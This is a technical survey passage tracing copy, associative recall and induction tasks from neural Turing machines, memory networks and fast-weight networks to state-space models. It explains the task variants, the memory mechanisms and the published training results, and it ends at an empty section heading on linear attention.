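# Associative recall and copy tasks, from neural Turing machines to tests of induction in state-space models

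## What copy, associative recall and induction tasks ask of a network

Associative recall is a memory test for neural networks. The network reads a list of items, sees one of them again, and must return the item that stood next to it. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, in *Zoology* (2023), trace the idea to psychological models of how people associate and retrieve information, which inspired a line of artificial memory networks from 1969 onward. Since 2014 researchers have trained new network designs on the test to find out whether the networks can store and retrieve what they have just read. In the related copy task, the network reads a random sequence and must reproduce it in order. The newer term "induction" comes from research at the AI company Anthropic in 2021 and 2022 on transformers, the design behind most large language models. That research described components called "induction heads",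 whose behaviour closely resembles associative recall.

The string c 9 k 8 j 3 f 1 can illustrate all three tasks. In a copy task, the network reads the whole string and then writes it out again. In associative recall, the network reads the string, sees k again, and must answer 8. In an induction task, the string is part of a longer text in which k appears again, and a network with induction behaviour predicts 8 as the next character even though nothing marks k as a question. Associative recall and induction need roughly the same memory, but researchers have used half a dozen versions of these tests, and some of the differences matter a lot.

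### The versions of the task

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) used both copy and associative recall tasks. In the copy task, the network received between 1 and 20 random eight-bit vectors, then an end marker, then no input while it produced its output. Without input to prompt it, the network has to keep track of its own place in the sequence. It does not have to compare items, because the seventh vector comes out seventh whatever its bits are.

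If every sequence in the copy task has the same length, the correct output is just the input after a fixed delay. Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that a network can then succeed by keeping track of time alone. The random lengths in the 2014 version prevent the simplest form of this shortcut, because the delay grows with the length of the sequence. Gu and Dao prefer a variant called selective copying, which scatters 16 tokens (single symbols or pieces of text) at random intervals through a sequence of 4,096 that is otherwise filler, so the network must distinguish the tokens to copy from the ones to ignore.

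In the associative recall task of Graves and colleagues, an item consists of three six-bit vectors, 18 random bits in all, with delimiters on either side. The network receives two to six items, then one of them again as the query, and must produce the item that came next in the list. Any item but the last can be the query. An item in the middle of the list is therefore both the answer to a query about its predecessor and the key to its successor. Graves and colleagues wanted an example of what programmers call indirection, in which one piece of data points to another.

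*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) separates the roles of key and value. Each string is a series of letter-digit pairs, in which the letter is the key and the digit is its value, followed by two question marks and one of the letters. The correct answer to c9k8j3f1??c is 9. No letter occurs twice among the pairs, so a key never has two values, though two keys may share one (in j0a5s5z2??a, both a and s go with 5). The network can also tell keys from values by the type of symbol, which it could not do with the random bit patterns of 2014.

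Next-item recall is a special case of key-value recall. Arora and colleagues write the general problem as a sequence of triples, each with a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*. At step *i* the network must look for an earlier step *j* whose key *k<sub>j</sub>* equals the query *q<sub>i</sub>*, and return *v<sub>j</sub>*. The problem becomes next-item recall when each item is its own key and its value is the item that follows it.

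Induction fits the same scheme. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head purely by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An attention head is one of several units in a transformer layer that select earlier tokens to read from. It counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises that token's score as the next prediction. Given ... A B ... A, the head makes B more likely. The tokens are random so that the model cannot predict them from word pairs it learned in training. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning: B followed A before, so it will probably follow A again.

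The 2014 task has this same relation between input and correct output, with 18-bit items in place of tokens. It has only one query, at the end, marked by a delimiter, whereas an induction head works at every position without such a marker.

Induction also yields a kind of copying. Once the model has produced B, B becomes the current token, the head finds what followed B, and so on, which is why Olsson and colleagues expect such heads to be good at repeating whole passages. The trick would fail on the 2014 copy task, where the network receives no input during the output phase, unless the network somehow fed its own answers back to itself. (It would also go astray wherever one item occurs twice with different successors.)

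Another task in *Neural Turing Machines* is perhaps closer to induction, because it has no query. For each sequence, Graves and colleagues drew a random table giving the probability that the next bit is a one after each of the 32 possible runs of five bits. They then generated 200 bits from the table, and the network had to predict them one at a time. The best possible predictor counts what followed the same five bits earlier in the sequence. If ones followed *N*<sub>1</sub> times and zeros *N*<sub>0</sub> times, it gives a one the probability (*N*<sub>1</sub> + ½) / (*N*<sub>1</sub> + *N*<sub>0</sub> + 1). After two ones and a single zero, that is 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%. An induction head also predicts from what came next earlier in the sequence, but it needs only one match, whereas this predictor counts them all.

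The name "induction head", first used for a network component, was then also used for a test. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) included an "Induction Head" task, with sequences of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 20, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the paper that introduced a network layer called H3. A special marker appears once somewhere in the sequence and again at the end, and the network must return the token that came right after the first marker. With # as the marker, c 9 # 8 j 3 f 1 # should give 8.

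The induction heads test is narrower than the behaviour it is named after. The marker is the same in every sequence, so a network can learn during training to wait for it, store the one token that follows, and ignore everything else. An induction head can't rely on a fixed marker, because any token may turn out to be the key. Fu and colleagues knew that one key is easier than several, and they ran associative recall as a separate test (a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a should give 2). That test has the older name, but it is closer to what induction heads do than the test named after them. The label has remained in use anyway. Gu and Dao call induction heads "a simple task", and give the example of a model that has read "Harry Potter" and should predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Readers of these papers have to check each time whether "induction heads" means a part of a transformer or a test that a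 network without attention heads might pass.

Later versions mostly made recall harder. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used both letters and digits as keys and as values, so that the sequence a 1 b e 3 f b should give e. They also tried longer sequences and larger vocabularies, arguing that success with ten tokens shows only that a model is structurally capable of recall.

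Arora and colleagues objected that earlier tests had a single query in a fixed place, whereas a language model may need several lookups at once, anywhere in a text. They define multi-query associative recall (MQAR) as applying the A B ... A → B rule at every position. If the current token has occurred before, the network should return the token that followed it. After A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, the queries A, C, F, E and B should give 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Their experimental data are slightly more restrictive than this definition. Half of the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary serve only as keys and the other half only as values. All the pairs come at the start of the sequence, and each key reappears once, at a distance drawn from a power law, because they had found that repeated word pairs in real text mostly recur close together.

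| Version | Keys in a sequence | Keys and values from one vocabulary? | Key known in advance? | Queries | Blind guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-item recall, Graves and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Yes | No | 1 | 1 in 262,144 |
| Letter-digit recall, Ba and colleagues | 4 in the example | No | No | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| "Induction head" task, Fu and colleagues | 1 | No, the key is a special marker | Yes | 1 | 1 in 20 |
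| Associative recall, Fu and colleagues | 4 in the example | No, in the example | No | 1 | 1 in 4, as the authors list it |
| Associative recall, Poli and colleagues | 3 in the example | Yes | No | 1 | 1 in 30, with 30 tokens |
| MQAR as generated, Arora and colleagues | 8 to 64 at length 256 | No | No | 1 per key | 1 in 4,096 |

Most of the figures in the last column are one divided by the number of possible answers. The 1 in 4 is an exception. A blind guess among ten tokens would be right 10% of the time, so this figure is presumably the chance of guessing correctly among the four values in a sequence like the printed example. Guessing among the items in the sequence is often the more informative baseline, because only a score well above it shows that the network has linked values to keys. A network that has stored the digits of c9k8j3f1, but not which letter each belongs to, can still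 pick one of the four and be right a quarter of the time. In the 2014 task with six items, a random choice among the items other than the query is right one time in five.

### What each kind of network keeps of the past

The difficulty of these tests depends on what a network can store as it reads. A recurrent network's only record of the sequence is its recurrent state, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates with every new token. Ba and colleagues describe this state as a short-term memory whose capacity grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units, and the same limit holds for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design with gates that help information persist. The trained weights hold far more, but in an ordinary recurrent network they stay the same while it reads, so they cannot record that c went with 9 in this string. Because the query comes last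 and could be any of the four letters, the state must hold all four pairs by the time the network reaches the question marks.

An attention layer, the core of a transformer, avoids compressing the sequence by storing two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the layer computes a query vector, compares it with all the stored keys, and returns an average of the stored values, weighted toward those whose keys match best. (In the recall tests a key is an item in the sequence, while in attention every token gets a key vector, including the digits.) The drawback is that longer texts need far more computation, with about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about fifty million for 10,000.

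State-space models (SSMs) go back to a fixed-size state, in a form that computers can process quickly, at a cost that grows roughly in line with the length of the text. In the notation of Fu and colleagues, the state *x* and the output *y* at step *i* depend on the input *u* as follows:

*x<sub>i</sub>* = **A***x*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + **B***u<sub>i</sub>*

*y<sub>i</sub>* = **C***x<sub>i</sub>* + **D***u<sub>i</sub>*

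In the plain version, the matrices **A**, **B**, **C** and **D** are fixed once training ends. Applying the first equation repeatedly shows that an input from *n* steps ago is multiplied by **CA**<sup>*n*</sup>**B** in the current output, a factor that depends only on how long ago the input came. If the state is a single number and **A** is 0.9, an input from ten steps ago has shrunk to about 35% of its original strength, whether it was the crucial digit or filler. This works well for copying with a fixed delay but poorly for recall, where the digit to retrieve can be at any distance and only the letter before it identifies it. H3 addresses this by adding multiplications between signals, and Mamba by letting some of the matrices vary with the input.

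In Gu and Dao's account of the trade-off, attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress the past at all, while a recurrent model is efficient but only as good as its compressed summary of the past. Recall tests measure how good that summary is, but they differ greatly in how much it must hold. The "induction head" task of Fu and colleagues requires it to hold one token, while the largest MQAR sequences in the table require 64 pairs.

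### One task, several possible mechanisms

Two networks could both output 9 for the input c9k8j3f1??c. One could store the whole input and search it for an earlier c. The other could have a compartment for each of the 26 letters and put the 9 in compartment c as soon as it arrived, so it would not need to search at the end. Their scores would be the same. Two networks that do the same task equally well may therefore use different mechanisms, which is the main difficulty in deciding how much of the induction-head finding was new in 2022.

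The finding has four parts, and each could be old or new independently of the others. The first is the task of returning what followed A. The second is the procedure, the steps by which a network finds the answer. The third is the circuit, the components of a trained network that carry out those steps. The fourth is an explanatory claim about in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from its current input, with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, and proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in large transformers. The task was not new, because next-item recall in the 2014 paper has the same form. That paper is much weaker evidence about whether the other three parts were new, because a network could pass its test without containing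 anything like an induction head.

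## Training experiments on networks with external memory

### Losing information over long delays

Researchers designed copy and recall tasks around a weakness of recurrent networks, which tend to lose information over long delays. This is partly because training passes the error at the end of a sequence back, step by step, to the point where the relevant input arrived, and each step multiplies this error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, the signal shrinks to about 0.003% of its size over 100 steps, and the network gets almost no information about what it should have stored. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable, which is the exploding gradient problem.

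Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to deal with them. Graves and colleagues reduce its central idea to one equation:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *g* · *i*(*t*)

Here *x* is the content of a memory cell, *i* is the new input, and *g* is a gate whose setting depends on the context. The old content carries over with a factor of exactly 1, so it neither fades nor explodes, and a closed gate stops new input from changing it.

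The 1997 paper also supplied tests that others reused. In the adding problem, a network reads a long list of numbers, two of them marked, and must give the sum of those two. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2015) also based its "copying memory problem" on the 1997 experiments. The network receives ten random symbols from an alphabet of eight, then *T* − 1 blanks and a marker, and must then write out the ten symbols in order. A network with no memory could output blanks and guess at the end, for an average error of 10 ln 8 / (*T* + 20), so only an error below that is evidence of memory. The LSTM beat this baseline at *T* = 100 but not at 200, 300 or 500. It did well on the adding problem even at length 750, so the delay alone probably didn't cause its failures at copying, which requires holding ten symbols in order rather than a single number.

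Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a recurrent network with a unitary matrix, which preserves the length of any vector and so avoids shrinking the stored signal. The network solved the task at all four delays. *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reported success with a related design at delays of 1,000 and 2,000.

A control experiment in *Associative Long Short-Term Memory* (Danihelka, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) makes these scores look less impressive. A network that only shuffled its state between inputs, using a fixed, untrained random permutation, also solved the task quickly at a delay of 100. The task used ten symbols every time and a fixed delay, which allows the timing shortcut that Gu and Dao describe. When Danihelka and colleagues varied the number of symbols between one and ten, the unitary network learned much more slowly.

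### How the neural Turing machine works

In 2014, Graves and colleagues introduced the neural Turing machine, which moves storage out of the recurrent state and into a separate memory matrix **M**. In an LSTM, the number of trained weights grows with the square of the number of memory cells, so adding memory makes the network much bigger. The matrix had 128 rows of 20 numbers in all their experiments, and extra rows add no trained weights. A "controller", either an LSTM or a simpler feedforward network with no memory of its own, uses read and write heads to access the matrix.

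A head does not choose a single row. It gives every row *i* a weight *w*(*i*), and the weights are never negative and add up to one. Reading returns the weighted average of the rows:

**r** = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*(*i*) **M**(*i*)

Writing first erases and then adds:

**M**′(*i*) = **M**<sub>old</sub>(*i*) [1 − *w*(*i*) **e**]

**M**<sub>new</sub>(*i*) = **M**′(*i*) + *w*(*i*) **a**

The controller outputs an erase vector **e**, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector **a**. A number in a row is erased completely only if both the row's weight and the matching entry of **e** are 1, and a row with weight 0 keeps its contents. The operations are blurry so that a small change in any weight changes the output slightly, which lets gradient descent train the controller.

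The head arrives at its weights in four steps. It begins with a content-based lookup, comparing a key vector **k** from the controller with each row by cosine similarity *K*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

*w*<sup>c</sup>(*i*) = exp(β *K*[**k**, **M**(*i*)]) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(β *K*[**k**, **M**(*j*)])

*K*[**u**, **v**] = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

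The controller also sets β, which determines how strongly the weighting favors the best match. If the memory has three rows with similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, the best match gets 51% of the weight when β = 1 and 99.7% when β = 10.

Next, the head mixes these weights with the ones it used at the previous time step. A gate *g* near 1 means a fresh lookup, and a gate near 0 means that the head stays where it was:

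*w*<sup>g</sup>(*i*) = *g* *w*<sup>c</sup>(*i*) + (1 − *g*) *w*<sub>previous</sub>(*i*)

It can then shift the weights along the memory. The controller outputs a distribution *s* over allowed shifts, such as one row back, none, or one row forward, and the rows form a circle, so the last one leads back to the first:

*w*<sup>s</sup>(*i*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sup>g</sup>(*j*) *s*(*i* − *j*)

If *s* is not certain, the shift blurs the weights. A head that focuses on one row and shifts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has only 80% of its weight on the intended row afterwards, and 66% after doing so twice. The last step therefore sharpens the weights with an exponent γ of at least 1:

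*w*(*i*) = *w*<sup>s</sup>(*i*)<sup>γ</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sup>s</sup>(*j*)<sup>γ</sup>

With γ = 3, the 80% becomes 99.6%.

The machine can step through a list by shifting without a lookup, as copying requires. It can also look up a row and then shift by one to reach the row after the match. The design therefore supplied almost exactly the operations needed for next-item recall. The machine still had to learn when to use them, and after training it did combine lookup with shifting.

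### Copy and recall scores

On the copy task, the neural Turing machine learned much faster than a three-layer LSTM and reached a lower error. The version with a feedforward controller had only 17,162 trained weights, against about 1.35 million for the LSTM. The LSTM was nearly perfect up to the training limit of 20 vectors but degraded rapidly on longer sequences, and the stretch it got right at the start became shorter as the sequences became longer. The neural Turing machine copied 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 it output one vector twice, which pushed everything after it back by a step, so the copy looked nearly right but scored badly. Beyond 128 vectors, the memory is full and new writes replace old ones.

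Graves and colleagues also trained the networks to copy a sequence several times in a row, with up to ten vectors per sequence and up to ten repetitions. Both the LSTM and the neural Turing machine learned this perfectly. When the researchers doubled either number, the LSTM failed. The neural Turing machine handled longer sequences and kept copying beyond ten repetitions, but it failed to track the number of repetitions and predicted the end of the sequence after every one beyond the eleventh.

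The gap was wider in associative recall. The neural Turing machine got close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not reached zero after a million. Six items contain only 108 random bits, and the LSTM had 768 memory cells, so it probably had enough room but did not learn to use it. The result is much stronger evidence about what each design can learn by gradient descent than about what it could store.

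The neural Turing machine with a feedforward controller was still nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the training maximum, and its average loss on lists of 15 was below one bit, compared with 18 bits for blind guessing. Such length generalisation is the best evidence that training experiments can give about a network's procedure without examining its internals, because a network that had learned a separate routine for each list length would have no routine for a list of 12.

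Other researchers had some difficulty reproducing the results. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) notes that the original team published no code, and that there were reports for three of seven public implementations that gradients sometimes became invalid numbers and ruined the training run. Collier and Beel suspected that the cause was the initial contents of the memory, which the published description did not specify. They compared three ways of initializing the memory, with ten training runs each. Filling it with a tiny constant worked best. With random initial contents, which five of the seven public implementations used, the network failed to learn copying in the time allowed and took 5.3 times as long to learn recall.

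With the memory initialized to a constant value, Collier and Beel matched the published learning speed on both tasks, and their LSTM again failed to learn recall in the time allowed. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, improved on the original copying score. After training on lengths up to 20, only 36 of 10,000 test sequences of length 120 contained an error, and none had more than one wrong bit. Repetition remained hard, with mistakes in 4,418 of 10,000 outputs when the task was to repeat ten vectors 20 times. The original findings therefore hold up, but they depend on details unrelated to external memory, so a failed run is weak evidence against the architecture.

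### Memory networks and stored facts

Shortly before the neural Turing machine appeared, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) at Facebook described another design with external memory in their paper *Memory Networks*. They mentioned recurrent networks' trouble with copying as one motivation, but they tested their design on questions about stored facts.

It puts each sentence into the next free slot, unchanged. To answer a question *x*, it scores every stored sentence *y* by

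*s*(*x*, *y*) = Φ(*x*)<sup>T</sup> **U**<sup>T</sup> **U** Φ(*y*)

where Φ lists which words a text contains and the learned matrix **U** turns that list into a shorter vector. The score is high when the vectors of the question and the sentence are similar. The network takes the best match, adds it to the question, and can search again. In one story Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. Asked where the milk is, the network first finds "Joe left the milk" and then, with that sentence added to the query, "Joe travelled to the office".

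In the hardest version of these simulated stories, Weston and colleagues' memory network answered 99.9% of questions correctly when it searched its memory twice and 44.4% when it searched once, while an LSTM answered 29.0% correctly. The comparison somewhat favors the memory network, because its training data marked the sentences that supported each answer, and an LSTM cannot easily use such labels.

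Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for those labels. They replaced the choice of a single best sentence with a weighted average, as in the neural Turing machine:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(**u** · **m**<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(**u** · **m**<sub>*j*</sub>)

**o** = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* **c**<sub>*i*</sub>

The network in "End-To-End Memory Networks" (2015) encodes a question as a vector **u** and each sentence of a story as two vectors, **m** for matching and **c** for reading out, using separately learned matrices. These vectors correspond to the query, key and value in a transformer's attention layer. The network weights each **c** by how well its **m** matches **u**, sums the results to get **o**, then adds **o** to **u** and searches again. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of questions about short synthetic stories,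 the average error fell from 25.8% with one search to 15.6% with two and 13.3% with three. An LSTM had an error of 51.3%, and a memory network trained with labels showing which sentences support the answer had an error of 6.7%.

A further version lets the researcher choose different text for the key and the value. Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key was the film and the relation "directed by", and the value was "Ridley Scott". When the source was a Wikipedia article, the key could be a window of seven words and the value the middle word, since the surrounding words tend to match the question and the middle word tends to be the answer. On about 10,000 test questions about films, using different text for the key and the value raised accuracy from 78.5% to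 93.9% with a database of facts, and from 69.9% to 76.2% with Wikipedia text.

Question answering of this kind is harder than recall of random pairs because a question rarely repeats the stored wording, so the network has to learn which words go together, and it may have to combine two facts. But the facts about films are the same in training and testing, which makes the task easier because a network can learn some of them in its weights. Miller and colleagues included a system that had no access to stored facts, and it still answered 54.4% of the questions correctly. This would be impossible with random pairs, because the right answer exists only in the current sequence. The simulated stories are closer to random pairs in this respect, since the milk ends up somewhere different each time. Memory networks also have less to learn than the neural Turing machine, which has to learn what to write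 and where. In a memory network, sentences go into slots automatically, and in the key-value version a person decides what counts as a key.

### Later designs on copy and recall

Danihelka and colleagues wanted key-value storage without separate slots. In their Associative LSTM, keys and values are vectors of complex numbers, and multiplying a key **r** by its value **x**, element by element, binds the two together. The network adds all the products into a single vector, or trace:

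**c** = **r**<sub>1</sub>**x**<sub>1</sub> + **r**<sub>2</sub>**x**<sub>2</sub> + **r**<sub>3</sub>**x**<sub>3</sub>

Multiplying **c** by the inverse of **r**<sub>2</sub> gives **x**<sub>2</sub> plus noise from the other two pairs. The noise grows with every pair, so the network keeps several traces, each with the keys scrambled differently, and averages what it retrieves from them to cancel part of the noise. If the number of traces grows in proportion to the number of pairs, the retrieval error stays about the same.

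Their recall test imitates a programming language. An input such as s(ml,a),s(qc,n),q(ml) sets the variable ml to a and qc to n, then queries ml, so the answer is a. Each query follows one to four assignments, with random names of up to four letters. An Associative LSTM with 128 units and four or eight traces learned this easily. An ordinary LSTM with 512 units was slower, and one with 128 units did worse than an Associative LSTM with a single trace. The Associative LSTM also learned to copy sequences of varying length, the task that had slowed the unitary network. It learned more steadily than a neural Turing machine, but Danihelka and colleagues acknowledge that the neural Turing machine had generalised better to longer sequences in earlier work.

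The main practical problem with the neural Turing machine was how much time and storage it took to train. Every read and write touches every row, and training has to keep a copy of the whole memory for each time step. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) calculated that 64,000 rows would need 29 gigabytes for a sequence of 100 steps. Their sparse access memory reads only the few rows that match best, typically four or eight, and writes only to rows it has just read or to the least recently used row. It needed 7.8 megabytes for the same sequence, plus 53 megabytes to set up the network. With a million rows, one training pass took 7 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds for the neural Turing machine.

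Rae and colleagues used copying and recall to check that this shortcut did not harm learning. (They list recall as one of the original tasks, but describe it as using three to six key-value pairs, which differs from next-item recall.) The sparse network learned copying about as fast as the dense ones, and recall faster. They then made the tasks harder in stages, doubling the maximum difficulty whenever the error fell below a threshold. In recall, the sparse network progressed to sequences of more than 4,000 steps, well beyond the dense networks. However, it had two million rows and the dense networks only 64, because the researchers had given all of them about the same amount of computer memory. The comparison therefore shows how much recall is possible with a given amount of hardware, but is weak evidence about which network learns a better procedure. Better evidence on that point comes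 from a separate test of generalisation, in which the sparse network could handle recall sequences of 200,000 steps after training on sequences of up to 10,000.

The differentiable neural computer, which Graves and colleagues published in 2016 as a successor to the neural Turing machine, also records the order in which it writes to memory. In Collier and Beel's 2018 tests, it learned associative recall at the same speed as the neural Turing machine, although a record of write order should help with recalling the next item. It learned to copy about 1.2 times as fast. Each network had a memory of 128 rows of 20 numbers, with one read head and one write head. Both learned to copy in between a fifth and a quarter of the time an LSTM took.

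### From random sequences to ordinary text

All these networks trained only on thousands of examples of copying or recall. Such experiments can show that a design is able to learn the skill and apply it to longer inputs. They don't show whether the skill would improve predictions of ordinary text, or whether a network trained on such text would ever learn it, since most words there are predictable in other ways.

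The few results on text and question answering from this period were mixed. Associative LSTM was clearly better than an LSTM at retrieving variables, but the two did about equally well when Danihelka and colleagues trained them on 100 million characters of Wikipedia (less a final portion for testing). The neural Turing machine had done very well on recall, but it was the weakest of the memory networks that Rae and colleagues tried on bAbI. They suspected that it lacked a good way to allocate free memory, which matters little in a recall test with six items.

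End-to-end memory networks did slightly better than LSTMs on ordinary text. Sukhbaatar and colleagues stored the most recent words of a text, one per slot, and trained the network to predict the next word. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words, it reached a perplexity of 111, against 115 for an LSTM. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a larger sample from Wikipedia, the perplexities were 147 and 154. Some of the network's searches concentrated on the last few words, and others spread over the whole memory. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compare this to older language models that combined short word sequences with a cache of recently used words.

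A cache makes every recent word more likely to recur, whatever the current word is, so it does not perform induction. Each memory slot held one word and its position, so a search that found an earlier occurrence of the current word A would return A itself. Finding B, the word that followed it, would take another step that used the positions. The network could search several times and might have learned to do this, but the published measurements give only the average weight at each position in the memory. Those averages would look much the same for a cache as for a search that found the right B every time.

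## Training experiments on networks with fast weights

### Storing memories in connections

Networks with external memory store what they have read in a separate matrix, while networks with fast weights store it in their own connections. Unlike ordinary weights, fast weights change at every step of a sequence, so they can record that c goes with 9 in one string and discard that pairing before the next. They can also hold more than the units' activities can, because a layer of 100 units has 100 activities but up to 10,000 connections.

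Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection a slow weight for long-term knowledge and a fast weight that decays toward zero, and added the two. They trained a small network on 100 random pairs of ten-bit patterns for 1,300 passes through the set. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on only ten of the old pairs, the other 90 at first recovered almost as well. The network stores each pair across many connections, so relearning a few pairs pushes all the weights back toward their earlier values.

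That is memory for pairs but not associative recall, because the network needed hundreds of passes to learn pairs that a recall test presents once. Hinton and Plaut did list one-trial storage and temporary binding among the possible uses of fast weights. They credited the idea of binding to work by von der Malsburg and Feldman in the early 1980s and did not test it themselves.

Four years later, *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) reported a network that learned to bind a value to a variable and retrieve it. A slow network, trained by gradient descent, read the input and output changes to the weights of a fast network, which served as the memory. In the main experiment, carried out by the student Klaus Bergner, the variable was the location of a parked car. A simulated driver parked in one of three slots, left for a random number of time steps, then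 returned and drove off. The slow network received a signal for the slot only at the moment of parking, and it also had three inputs of random noise. The fast network had a single input unit, named "WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?", and one output unit for each slot. When the input unit came on, the fast network had to activate the output unit for the correct slot.

Schmidhuber's 1992 paper *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* also describes an experiment on temporary variable binding. The system learned the task within 6,000 time steps by making a strong temporary connection from the question unit to the slot in use.

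The early papers therefore included binding and retrieval, but on a very small scale. The parking task has one key, which never changes, and three possible values, so two bits of memory would be enough. It resembles the "Induction Head" task of Fu and colleagues, in which the network can also learn in advance which key will matter. However, the car keeps moving, so the network has to replace old values with new ones, which the 2014 recall task never required.

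Schmidhuber described two ways for the slow network to set the fast weights. In the first, it has one output for every fast weight. This becomes impractical in large networks, since connecting 100 units to 100 others would take 10,000 outputs. In the second, it has one output for each unit, 200 in this case, and changes each weight by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. The table of all these products is called an outer product. Both methods worked in a simpler experiment, where the network had to respond to an event B only if it was the first B since the last A. Learning took 300 steps with separate outputs and 800 with outer products. The parking experiment used separate outputs, so it is not evidence that a network could learn binding with outer products, the method later work relies on.

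### Why reading fast weights amounts to attention

Ba and colleagues did without a network that decides what to store. Their recurrent network stores every one of its hidden states automatically, in a fast weight matrix **A**:

**A**(*t*) = λ**A**(*t* − 1) + η**h**(*t*)**h**(*t*)<sup>T</sup>

Here **h**(*t*) is the vector of hidden unit activities at step *t*. Its outer product with itself, **h**(*t*)**h**(*t*)<sup>T</sup>, strengthens the connections between units that are active together. The decay rate λ (0.9 in the recall experiment) makes old entries fade, and η (0.5 in the same experiment) sets the strength of new ones. Training changes only the slow weights, which determine the hidden states.

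If **A** starts at zero, two steps produce

**A**(2) = λη**h**(1)**h**(1)<sup>T</sup> + η**h**(2)**h**(2)<sup>T</sup>

and *t* steps produce

**A**(*t*) = η Σ<sub>τ=1…*t*</sub> λ<sup>*t*−τ</sup> **h**(τ)**h**(τ)<sup>T</sup>

To read from the matrix, the network multiplies it by its present state **h**. Each term of the sum then contains the product **h**(τ)**h**(τ)<sup>T</sup>**h**. The grouping of a matrix product does not affect the result, so the last two factors can be multiplied first. They give a single number, the scalar product of the past state and the present one, which is large when the two are similar. Therefore

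**A**(*t*)**h** = η Σ<sub>τ=1…*t*</sub> λ<sup>*t*−τ</sup> [**h**(τ) · **h**] **h**(τ)

The right-hand side is a sum of past states, each weighted by its scalar product with the present state and by its age. A network that stored every past state and compared each one with the present state would get exactly the same result. In c9k8j3f1??c, the 9 arrives at step 2, and the network reads from **A**(10) when it processes the final c. The state from step 2 has an age factor of 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.43, so to have the same influence as the state from step 10, its scalar product with the present state must be more than twice as large.

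This attention is simpler than a transformer's because it has no softmax, the exponential weighting that favours the best match, and each past state serves as both key and value. If the query c matched only the state formed when the network first read c, the matrix would return that state, which contains no 9. The state after the 9 must therefore keep some trace of the c before it. The slow weights carry part of each state into the next, so they can provide this trace, and presumably they learned to do so. Ba and colleagues measured the network's accuracy but did not examine its stored states.

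### Letter-digit recall with 20, 50 and 100 units

Ba and colleagues generated 100,000 strings such as c9k8j3f1??c for training, 10,000 for tuning and 20,000 for testing. They compared fast weights with an LSTM, with the Associative LSTM that Danihelka and colleagues had designed for key-value storage, and with a plain recurrent network. (Fu and colleagues later used a version of this task to test H3.) The percentages of wrong answers were:

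| Network | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 62.11% | 60.23% | 0.34% |
| LSTM | 60.81% | 1.85% | 0% |
| Associative LSTM | 60.13% | 1.62% | 0% |
| Fast weights | 1.81% | 0% | 0% |

The failing networks all had error rates of about 60%, well below the 90% expected from guessing digits at random. If a network stored which digits had occurred but not which letter each belonged to, its best strategy would be to output the most frequent digit. With four pairs, as in the printed examples, this would be wrong about 62% of the time. The small LSTMs had therefore probably learned to store the digits without binding them to letters.

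Networks with fast weights did much better than the LSTM with 20 units, slightly better with 50 and no better with 100. Fast weights provide more memory per unit. A 20-unit network has, in addition to its 20 activities, a symmetric matrix of 400 numbers, of which 210 can vary independently. An LSTM can compensate by having more units. Even the 20-unit LSTM's failure may be partly a failure of learning, since four letter-digit pairs contain only about 27 bits, which 20 real-valued activities could in principle hold.

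Ba and colleagues call the experiment a toy task to which their method is "very well suited". The comparison with past states is part of the network's equations, so training only has to find hidden states that make the comparison useful. Success is therefore weak evidence that a network without this built-in comparison would learn to make one.

In two other experiments, the networks had to combine a series of small image patches. On handwritten digits, the error with 50 units was 7.21% for fast weights and 12% for the LSTM. With 200 units it was 0.85% and 1.10%, so the gap again shrank as the networks grew. On facial expressions, fast weights were still clearly more accurate with 200 units, at 86.3% against 81.3%. Ba and colleagues also trained networks to play a simple game in which the screen went blank while a ball was falling and the network had to catch it from memory. The network with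 fast weights learned faster than the LSTM, and its lead was greater on a larger screen. None of the experiments involved predicting text.

### Linear attention as a fast-weight network

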